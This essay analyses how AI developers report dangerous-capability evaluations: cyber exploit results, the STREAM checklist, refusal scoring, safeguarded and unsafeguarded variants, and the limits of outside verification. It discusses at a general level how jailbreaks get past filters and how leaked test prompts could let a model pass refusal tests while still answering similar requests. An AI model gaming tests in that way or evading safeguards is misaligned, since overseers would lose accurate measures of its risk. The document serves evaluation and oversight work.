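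OpenAI's browser and kernel tests seem to conflict with Irregular's finding. The two organisations may have used "hardened" differently or set different limits on time and computing. OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations because some systems might still be unpatched, so readers cannot tell whether the results really conflict. The evidence clearly shows that Astra can produce serious new exploits without expert guidance, but less clearly that it can do so across many of the best-defended systems. Rating the model Critical was the cautious choice, and if the rating is too high, OpenAI and its legitimate customers bear most of the harm.

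For GPT-6.2 the rating gives readers little new information. Thezvi thinks the tests show a moderate further gain. The UK institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, but Irregular's results were no better than those for GPT-6 Astra. Critical is the top level, so a model already rated Critical could become much more dangerous without its rating changing. Thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a fifth level.

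### Checking the 81 Firefox flaws

The results of cyber tests are easier to check and safer to publish than those of biological tests. Researchers can test a software flaw on a laboratory computer, and the software's maintainers can confirm that it exists, but nobody can safely test a model's plan for a new pathogen. Publishing the details of a flaw also becomes much less dangerous once users have installed the fix, whereas the insights that OpenAI's pandemic experts were looking for might stay dangerous indefinitely.

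OpenAI said that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified as high severity. It sent Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed fixes. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, then said publicly that the model had uncovered "previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities" and had helped Mozilla ship fixes.

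This is much stronger support than a company's own score. Mozilla could run the tests, and it had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own product. But it was not a complete outsider. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that Mozilla's security team already uses GPT-6 Cyber, and describes independent verification as limited so far. Grinstead's statement confirms the type of flaw but does not include the number 81. Mozilla normally publishes advisories for the security flaws it fixes, so outsiders may later be able to check the total.

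News reports differ on whether all the flaws had been patched. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, says they had. Help Net Security says Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and ETV Bharat reports that some other fixes were still in progress. The more limited accounts are more plausible, because patching takes time.

Mozilla can confirm that a flaw is real, new and serious, but it cannot tell from a bug report how much the researchers guided the model, how many false alarms they discarded or how much computing power they used. The 81 flaws are therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is useful to experts, but weaker evidence that it can work alone, which is part of the Critical definition.

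The new model's contribution is also hard to determine. Grinstead said that Mozilla had already hardened Firefox with several generations of frontier models, which suggests that older models had missed these flaws. But a longer search with an older model might have found some of them. OpenAI's Linux study offers a better comparison, because the company used the same testing system for both models. GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 kernel flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The exploits work only if the attacker already has ordinary access to the machine.

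The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the Linux study cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each exploited flaw. The total may not include the researchers' time, and the average doesn't separate easy flaws from hard ones. Unlike a success rate, though, the cost helps readers judge who could afford to repeat the work.

### When the finding is negative

Outsiders have no equivalent way to check Anthropic's statement that it sees "no indication" that Claude Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. Maintainers can confirm a flaw that a model found, but they get no report of the flaws it couldn't find. An outsider could refute the statement by getting the model to do something Anthropic had not seen, but a failed attempt would not prove the statement true.

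Anthropic's statement is also less precise than OpenAI's definition of Critical. "Novel" might refer to any zero-day exploit, in which case one confirmed exploit would contradict the statement. But if it refers only to a new method of attack, Anthropic could accept dozens of zero-day exploits without changing its conclusion.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, from earlier the same month, lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 among its cyber evaluations. It describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models overall in cybersecurity that the company had released. ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from known flaws, so a high score would not show whether a model can find and exploit new ones. A low score would be some evidence that it cannot, because a model that fails to exploit a flaw it has been given will probably struggle with one it has to find.

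Knowing what a developer was trying to build also doesn't help much in judging a model's cybersecurity risk. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not trained the model specifically for cyber tasks, and that any skill at them probably came from general improvement. OpenAI's first Critical model was also a general-purpose model.

A search of real software would be the better test, but a negative result depends on when the tester stops. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first browser exploit, so a tester who stopped after 24 hours would have recorded a failure.

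## How undisclosed methods change what a result means

A time limit is one of many testing choices that can change a result even when the model stays the same. Testers also choose the answer format, the tools a model may use, the number of attempts and how to score refusals. A reader who doesn't know these choices can easily misinterpret an accurate score.

### A checklist for test reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria, in six categories, for what a model card should disclose about each chemical or biological test. The authors include staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

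| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and the kind of attacker in question; scores that would suggest danger or rule it out; a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with the feared harm |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers | How hard the test is and how far to trust the grades |
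| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and other methods | Whether the model could have done better |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be due to chance |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another comparison and the reason for using it | What the score means in terms of human skill |
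| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; results that would have changed it; forecasts; time allowed for review; disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automated grader. Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and meeting its fuller version earns one. A developer meets the minimum on model versions by stating which ones it tested, which safeguards they had and whether customers get the same version. A developer that tested only an earlier version earns the full point by also estimating how far the released model differs in ability.

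McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer for each criterion. In one, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level that science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the ability, and would call for more tests. A reader of that card would know how the developer interpreted a score of 55 or 75 per cent, and that the developer had not chosen the threshold to suit the result.

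Some details are too dangerous to publish. A developer can still get credit for them if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the model card.

### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues, all of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the results show roughly the best practice of the time. For most tests, two analysts graded the card separately, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by a vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

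They counted how many of the applicable criteria each test met at least partly. OpenAI did best on an open-ended test about laboratory protocols, which met 11 of 20. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Reporting also varied within a card. OpenAI met only 8 of 22 on another test in the o3 card, a set of long-form biorisk questions.

Each company could improve by adopting practices the others already used. When Reed and colleagues combined the best example of each criterion from the three cards, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. No card met the other seven even partly. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete results that would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

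STREAM gives credit only for information in the card itself, so a low count doesn't always mean that a company kept something secret. For example, a human baseline doesn't count if it appears only in the paper that introduced the test. This rule is strict, but few readers will look up a separate paper for every test.

The Gemini card shows how leaving out such a baseline can change what a result means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This suggested performance at about expert level or above, rather than just modest progress over earlier models. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version.

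The Opus 4 card reported a test that used 33 private questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. Without a sample question, a reader cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. The test is also small, so a score of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

These cards are now historical and predate STREAM. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and parts of OpenAI's recent cards support that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) states that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, one of the elicitation details a reader needs. The passages Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 card give the purpose of each new biology test and, for Bio-Probe, the number and origin of the experiments.

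Practice has also improved at OpenAI, which has begun to publish a number with some of its decisions, as the GPT-Rosalind-6 case below shows. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 describes the expert exercise in detail but still omits the result that would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold. That omission matters most when the finding is negative.

### One correct answer or all of them

On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and o1 tied at 59 per cent when they had to pick one correct answer, but o3 led by 44 per cent to 35 when they had to identify every correct answer. The harder format can separate two models because guessing helps less. Suppose each question lists five statements, one of which is the right choice in the single-answer format. A model that guesses would score 20 per cent. If it had to judge whether each statement is true, guessing would get the whole question right only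 once in 32 tries, or about 3 per cent of the time.

The harder format also magnifies small differences in knowledge. If a question has five statements and the model must judge all of them correctly, a model that is right about 81 per cent of statements would get about 35 per cent of questions right, and one that is right about 85 per cent would get about 44. This calculation is only an illustration, because real questions differ in length and a model's mistakes on related statements tend to go together.

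The format also affects comparisons with people. Virology experts score 21.6 per cent on the test, according to SecureBio, and Reed and colleagues note that the experts took the harder version. The fair comparison is with o3's 44 per cent on that version, which is about twice the experts' score. Using its 59 per cent on the easier version makes o3 look almost three times as good as an expert.

Comparisons over time can go wrong by a larger margin. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the test. A reader who compared this with the 59 per cent in the o3 card would conclude that OpenAI's models had barely improved at virology in 19 months. But SecureBio's own score for o3 was about 17 points lower than Astra's, though part of that gap may be due to the way SecureBio now treats refusals.

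SecureBio also gave the model an updated version of the test that is harder to beat with shortcuts. The model again scored about 61 per cent, which is evidence that the score does not depend on test-taking tricks.

### Scoring a refusal

GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for life-science research, is the clearest example of a score that changed while the model stayed the same. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two products differ in which questions they answer and who may use them.

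A model with the same weights can refuse different requests depending on the user. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that it trained the model so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users the company has flagged as high risk. OpenAI may also loosen the boundary for approved scientists.

On a test of biorisk knowledge that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 per cent. Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent, so the 15-point gap may not mean that GPT-Rosalind-6 is the better model.

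A tester can score a refusal as wrong, score it as correct, or leave it out. The table applies these rules to two versions of a hypothetical model with equal knowledge. On a test of 100 questions, the strict version gets 60 right and 10 wrong and refuses 30. The permissive version gets 77 right and 13 wrong and refuses 10.

| Rule for refusals | Strict version | Permissive version |
|---|---|---|
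| Count as wrong | 60 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Leave out | 86 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Count as correct | 90 per cent | 87 per cent |

The permissive version looks much more knowledgeable if refusals count as wrong, while the strict version scores slightly higher if they count as correct. A tester finds that the two are equally knowledgeable only by leaving refusals out, which works here because the refused questions are no harder than the rest. In practice, a model is likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

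The figures of 78.3 and 63.3 per cent do not count refusals as correct. Dividing each by the share of questions the model answered gives about 86 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so refusals can account for the whole gap.

Infobae reports that OpenAI also calculated a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 with refusals counted as correct, which came to 85.0 per cent. Counting refusals this way moves the model from below to above 80 per cent, the company's indicator for High capability on this test.

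OpenAI uses the more generous rule, which counts refusals as successes, because refusals can hide what a model knows. The company wants a "conservative upper bound on performance", according to a passage from the GPT-6 Astra card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

This rule is sensible for deciding whether a model might have crossed a threshold, because it errs towards caution. Together with the raw score, it gives a range for what the model would score if it answered everything. The range is 78.3 to 85.0 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-6 and, by simple addition, 63.3 to 92.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Since the two products have the same weights, the narrower range is a better guide to the underlying ability of both. A reader with only the Astra figures would be far less certain of that ability.

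The rule works badly for measuring progress. If a new model refuses more often than the old one, its adjusted score can rise without any gain in knowledge. The LessWrong commentary suggests that this may have produced the few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's biology scores, and treats the other results as a sign that the model was less of an advance than expected. A table of refusal rates for both models on each test would show whether refusals explain the jumps.

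GPT-Rosalind-6's reported accuracy of 78.3 per cent and refusal rate of 9.4 per cent also add up to 87.7, not the reported 85.0. This is probably because OpenAI gave the model 32 attempts at each question and scored its most frequent answer. If the refusal rate covers all attempts, five refusals in 32 attempts at a question would add to it without changing the scored answer.

Taking the most frequent answer also raises the score. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of getting a question right on one attempt, its most frequent answer over 32 attempts will be right about 99 per cent of the time. The score of 78.3 per cent therefore overstates the chance that a scientist who asks one of these questions once will get the right answer. By contrast, OpenAI's genomics score for the same model, 37.7 per cent, counts success on a single attempt.

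### Web search for one model only

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 30 October it corrected a SecureBio score on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge, from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. Infobae reports that the original run used web search, while the comparison models had worked without it.

Both figures can be accurate, because one measures what the model can do with the internet and the other what it can do from memory. The higher figure may even be more relevant to a real attacker, who would have the internet. But readers can learn little about which model knows more by comparing one that can look things up with others that cannot.

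A correction of 2.4 points is almost as large as the improvement of about three points that SecureBio found between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test. One tool setting can thus affect a score almost as much as a new release does. SecureBio also found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor on World-Class Biology, and using the uncorrected score would make that decline look 2.4 points larger.

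OpenAI had already revised the same card on 22 September, after finding that it had misconfigured its runs of HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations. It recorded the change in a log at the top of the card. Such logs are useful because a card may circulate for months, and other people will copy its numbers into their own comparisons.

Even without an error, an older model's scores can change between cards. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. A reader who takes one score from the old card and another from the new one may therefore be comparing different versions, set-ups or both.

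Settings can also differ within a single card. In its August card, OpenAI states that it ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort but ran tests of safe behaviour, such as responses to disallowed requests, at the lowest settings available to customers. The capability tests are meant to find the model's upper limit, and the behaviour tests to reflect the vast majority of use. Together, the results still do not show how safely the model behaves when it is working at its most capable.

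OpenAI reported GPT-Rosalind-6's life-science results at the largest reasoning budget it tried, and it ran the genomics test in a different configuration from the one customers use. The model's success rate on that test was 37.7 per cent, up from 16.7 per cent for the previous version, but customers may not see the same gain.

### Safeguards on or off

A test with safeguards on measures the risk from an ordinary user of the product, while a test with them off measures what someone might get by breaking through them or stealing the model. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argued in 2025 that developers should report both. Drawing on that work, McCaslin and colleagues warn that a card with only the safeguarded results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

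SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much the configuration matters. One test measures whether the model will help someone evade the screening companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. SecureBio ran variants with the same checkpoint but different safeguards.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| Early variant, biological filters off | 2.1 per cent |
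| Updated variant, biological filters off | 100 per cent |
| Variants with all production safeguards | 100 per cent |
| Railfree variant | 0 per cent |

If OpenAI had asked only for a test of the production safeguards, SecureBio would have reported a perfect result. The test with the filters off showed that the early variant depended on the filters to block nearly all of the test requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request without filters. OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the problem.

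The second layer matters because a user may get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI may switch the filters off for trusted customers. The early variant sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio considered this only a partial protection, since a user could still apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra answered every request and scored 69.8 per cent on the task, slightly below the 72.8 per cent scored by the railfree GPT-6 Astra. A developer could therefore accurately report either that GPT-6.2 Astra blocks all requests of this kind or that it completes most of the task. A model card needs to include both results and the configuration that produced each.

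Testing a model without safeguards doesn't always find the upper limit of its ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than the helpful-only versions, including on chemical and biological tests in an OpenAI card. They suggest that the extra training that removes refusals may also damage the model's abilities. A developer that publishes just the helpful-only score could underestimate the danger, and readers would have no way to notice.

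### Tests that do not appear

A model card can describe every test in it perfectly and still mislead readers by leaving out others. For example, the Future of Life Institute noted a lack of biological and chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1. A reader cannot tell from such a gap whether a company never ran a test, which leaves the risk unknown, or ran one and knows the risk but did not publish the result.

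The number of tests a developer ran also affects how to interpret the results it publishes. Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a model that is no more capable than the last one, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant rise by luck. The chance that at least one test shows a rise is about 40 per cent. One worrying result out of ten is therefore weak evidence of danger, while the same result deserves more attention if the developer ran only one test. But a developer that dismissed every isolated result as luck would miss a real rise that only one test could detect.

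McCaslin and colleagues cite examples of selective reporting from ordinary performance tests, where companies have tried many versions of a model on a benchmark or compared themselves with rivals' outdated scores. They do not claim that this has happened with dangerous capabilities, only that it could. Companies would then have an incentive to report low scores rather than high ones, because a low score on a weapons test lets a company release the model with fewer restrictions.

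Companies also have good reasons to drop tests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI retired two sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum, and according to the LessWrong commentary, it was also replacing two of its biology tests for the Critical level. Announcing such changes is better than letting a test disappear, but replacing a test still breaks the series of results just when readers want to know how much the new model has improved. Developers could avoid this by running the old and new tests once on both the previous and new models before retiring the old test.

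STREAM does little about missing tests, because assessors grade only the tests a card includes. A company could raise its average score by leaving out a test it had documented badly. To find omissions, a reader would need a list of planned tests that the company published before it had the results.

### From scores to a rating

Developers often also leave out the rule that turns a set of scores into a decision. After the adjustment for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High indicators in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the model's High rating, according to Infobae. In spring 2025, as Reed and colleagues noted, Anthropic's card for Opus 4 already gave a threshold for each test, while OpenAI used its indicators internally. For GPT-Rosalind-6, readers can see OpenAI's indicator on the biorisk test, the score and how many evaluations the model passed.

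Whether passing three of the four tests makes a model High depends on the rule. Three is enough if the model must pass at least one test or more than half of them, but not if it must pass all four. The result also depends on the adjustment for refusals. Without it, GPT-Rosalind-6 falls below the indicator on the biorisk test. Because the adjustment can only raise a score, removing it could not produce a new pass on another test, so the model would pass at most two of the four and no longer more than half.

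The answer matters little in this case because GPT-Rosalind-6 shares its weights with a model that OpenAI already rates High. A lower rating would have made no sense, whatever the scores. The rule will matter more when a model approaches the Critical level in biology.

In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI introduces its ratings with "based on the assessment below, we determined". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he is not confident. He would worry more if they were not already rated Critical in cybersecurity. An informed reader of the card must therefore guess how close the decision was.

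Developers can reasonably argue that the tests are new and flawed, and that a rigid formula could force a company to ignore good evidence that the formula didn't anticipate. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk. Companies could revise the set as they learn more. A company that then reached a different conclusion would have to explain why, which seems fair because it would still be free to use its own judgment.

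The timing of the rule for what counts as a dangerous score matters as much as its content. If a developer sets the rule after seeing the scores, even honest staff may find reasons why a result falls short. Commercial pressure makes this more likely when a dangerous score would delay a release.

### Reporting standards as a remedy

Following STREAM would take developers little work compared with running the tests. McCaslin and colleagues designed it to cover work that a careful evaluator already does, found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and provide a three-page template. Following it would also have prevented several of the misreadings described above. Readers would know from a line on answer format not to compare o3's 59 per cent with later scores, and would have seen the mismatch over web search from a line on the tools each model had.

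Its scope is a bigger limitation. The first version covers question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It doesn't fully cover expert red-teaming or studies with human participants, which now provide some of the most relevant evidence about novel weapons. Anthropic's two-day exercise for Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's work with two pandemic experts would both need additional criteria. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the checklist to cybersecurity would be relatively easy. Much of it would carry over, but reports of long attacks on real software would also need details such as cost and time limits.

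The scoring system is also a rough guide because each criterion is worth at most one point, so a card can gain as much by stating the number of questions as by stating what would have changed the company's conclusion. The specific criteria a card misses are therefore more informative than its total score.

McCaslin and colleagues also mention Audit Cards, a complementary proposal by Staufer and colleagues to record the circumstances of an evaluation, including limits on computing power and data access, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. This record would help readers judge whether the testers had a fair chance of finding a problem.

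A developer can report only the conditions it knows about. When OpenAI first published its HealthBench results, it presumably did not know that the set-up was wrong, so it would have filled in a template with the set-up it thought it had used. Someone had to look at the runs to find the mistake.

A detailed report does not prove that a finding is true. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A card could therefore score full marks with a badly flawed evaluation. Full reporting would let critics identify the flaw, which is an improvement on a bare claim, but it would not protect them from false figures. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The official test procedure was public, and researchers uncovered the problem only by measuring the exhaust of cars on the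 road.

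## Why outsiders cannot repeat the tests, and what they can still check

The researchers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust could get hold of the cars. An outside researcher who doubts a risk finding usually cannot get hold of the model that the developer tested. The argument that outsiders cannot verify these findings has four premises:

1. To verify a finding, someone has to repeat the measurement or inspect the records behind it.
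2. Repeating the measurement requires the same checkpoint, the unsafeguarded variant if the developer used one, the test items and the elicitation.
3. The public product supplies few or none of these.
4. The developer holds the records.

If all four are true, outsiders have to take the finding on trust, which is a weak basis for a serious decision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which catalogues ways to check what AI developers are doing, rates self-reported evaluations as providing "very little confidence" on their own.

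The argument works well against a finding such as "not CB-2", which concerns a closed model, private tests and an ability the developer did not observe. It is weaker against other findings because each premise has exceptions.

### Repeating the measurement

Outsiders can sometimes verify a finding without replicating it or seeing the developer's records, because a model that can do something often produces a result that other people can examine. Mozilla's engineers, for example, ran the tests that OpenAI sent them and confirmed flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had found, without repeating OpenAI's search or reading its logs.

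An outsider can also run a different test of the same ability. If the results agree, the developer's conclusion becomes more credible, although the reported score remains unverified. If they disagree, either test may be flawed.

To repeat the original test, a researcher needs details that developers seldom publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the settings needed to rerun it. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations. For an ordinary benchmark, the only settings required were the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer.

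In the 180 cases where both the developer and someone else had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the other reporters gave 16.6 per cent of them on average. Most of the collection concerns general benchmarks, so these figures describe the industry's overall reporting habits and not its handling of weapons tests.

Missing settings make a failed replication hard to interpret. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold. Chance explains some of these gaps, because the threshold ignores sampling error. An outsider who gets a different score from the one on a card has not necessarily found a mistake by the developer.

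McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not let outsiders repeat the tests, because the model version, the tests themselves or the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) may be private.

### What the public product allows

Safeguards can hide what a model can do from researchers who have to wait for its public release, and usage limits may prevent them from doing enough runs for a statistically meaningful result (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Their tests also come too late to influence the release decision. Outsiders still have three useful options.

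Anyone who has the questions from a public benchmark can rerun it on the released product, and a new score can correct a misleading one, as SecureBio's retest of o3 did. Rerunning a benchmark works best when the developer says it tested the released version. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's final safety evaluations of GPT-5 used the released version.

Outside researchers cannot rerun private tests, and when they rerun public ones, they measure the model with its safeguards on. They also need to know which version of the model they are testing, because one product name can cover several. In August 2026, OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, its coding product, stayed on the July version. Two researchers testing "GPT-5.6 Sol" then could have measured different versions.

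**Testing open-weight models.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can keep the exact checkpoint, train it not to refuse, and test it with private questions on their own computers. They could, for instance, fill the gap in DeepSeek's reporting on R1. They still lack the developer's private test items and elicitation methods, but they can try stronger elicitation of their own.

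Testing released weights does not cover the strongest closed models. It may also reveal problems too late to act on, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Checks before release therefore matter more for open-weight models. For example, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test its open-weight gpt-oss models.

Some customers get approved access with looser safeguards, which lets them measure abilities that the public product hides. Anthropic, for example, lifted the relevant safeguards on Mythos 5 for "a small number of trusted partners". But some restrictions can remain, and GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses some requests from approved users. The developer also chooses who gets access, and a company approved for defensive security work may have little reason to audit the model card.

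Researchers without approval can try to get past the public safeguards, though they may need legal protection to do so safely. A successful attempt exposes a weakness in the safeguards, but researchers who fail learn little about the model's underlying ability.

Outside researchers lack the test records because developers choose not to share them. Anthropic let METR read an unredacted sabotage report, and any developer could share the transcripts of its biology tests in the same way. Ordinary readers get less access. Anthropic refers readers of the Mythos 5.1 card to its August 2026 Risk Report for part of its reasoning, but the public version of that report has redactions.

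### Why a finding of absence is harder to check

One success that others can reproduce proves that a model can do something, but failures, however many, only put an upper limit on how often it could be succeeding.

Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is *p*. The chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

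*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a tester sees no successes in 10 attempts, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 25.9 per cent. With no successes in 100 attempts, that limit falls to 3.0 per cent. A tester would need 299 straight failures to bring it down to 1 per cent.

Even at a success rate of 3 per cent, an attacker who made 25 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in cybersecurity, where another attempt may require only computing time. In biology, each attempt to carry out a plan could take weeks of laboratory work.

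The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tested task is the relevant one. A hundred failures on one protocol provide no precise estimate of the success rate on a different protocol.

Most importantly, the limit holds only for the elicitation that the tester used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a test called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. More runs with the original set-up would have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise but would not have revealed the higher rate.

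Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower limits on a model's abilities but not upper ones. This is strictly right, because nobody can rule out that an untried method would draw out more. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what a plausible attacker could get out of it, not the most that anyone ever could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle establish what attackers could do, if the testers were better at drawing out dangerous abilities. Developers have some advantages here, including versions of the model without safeguards and the option of extra training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the evaluations of 2024 met this standard, particularly against a well-funded state.

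A negative finding is therefore only as strong as the effort made to elicit the capability, and that effort is undisclosed. A report that the model failed could follow an afternoon of simple prompts or several months of work by specialists. OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it, saying that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

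### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have four main reasons to withhold details. The first is that some of the information is dangerous. A set of test questions about weapons could show a reader which steps matter most, and a good answer could help the reader carry them out.

Test questions can also leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. A leak makes a knowledge test overstate the danger. The error is worse on a refusal test, because a model trained on the test prompts could refuse all of them and still answer similar requests outside the test.

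The other two reasons are security and commercial secrecy. Someone with an unsafeguarded model could misuse it, and someone who knows how the filters work could tell others how to get round them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to possible words. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with vetting, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what each visitor opened.

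These reasons cover some details much better than others.

| Withheld detail | Best reason for withholding it | How far the reason goes |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of test items | Hazard; leakage into training data | Strong for weapons questions, but does not rule out one redacted sample |
| Transcripts and experts' findings | Hazard | Strong for the content, weak for scores and the number of attempts |
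| Model weights | Security; commercial value | Strong |
| Unsafeguarded variant | Misuse | Strong against public release, weaker against supervised access for vetted testers |
| Prompts, tools and extra training | Commercial value; help to attackers | Strong for the best techniques, weak for a general description |
| Name of the checkpoint and the safeguards active | None obvious | Weak |
| Number of runs and margin of error | None obvious | Weak |
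| Recruitment of the human baseline group | Privacy | Covers names, not numbers, qualifications or pay |
| Result that would have crossed the threshold | Hazard, if it describes a specific weapon | Weak for a score |

A developer that ran a test five times and compared the model with 12 paid virologists could publish both facts without helping anyone build a weapon. When a card omits such details, the reason is more likely to be haste, habit or a reluctance to invite criticism. Readers therefore can't assume that the fear of helping someone build a weapon explains everything a card leaves out.

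### Partial remedies

A redacted sample item gives readers some idea of what a private test requires. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example question that asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They blacked out the name of the pathogen and the property to enhance, and replaced most of the answer with notes on the length of the missing parts. They placed the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test requires a detailed plan rather than a recalled fact, but they learn nothing about how to carry out the plan.

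Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single item preserves many of the benefits of a private benchmark. But the developer chooses the item, so someone who has seen the whole test would need to confirm that the item is typical.

This is one use for an attestation, which can also cover details too hazardous even for a redacted sample, such as the prompts that worked best. But a statement that an outside body had received the test items would not show that the body had checked the scores.

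A developer could also prove that it had not changed a test or threshold after seeing the results, by publishing a cryptographic hash beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, any small change gives a different one, and with a good method nobody can work backwards to the file or construct another with the same hash. The procedure would have four steps:

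1. The developer writes the test items, the grading rules and the threshold into a file, and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash, with a date, before it runs the test.
3. It runs the test and publishes the result.
4. It gives the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

Without the random number, a reader could work out the threshold by hashing every value from 0 to 100 per cent and seeing which one matched the published hash. The developer would also have to publish only one hash for each test, since otherwise it could prepare several thresholds and reveal the most convenient.

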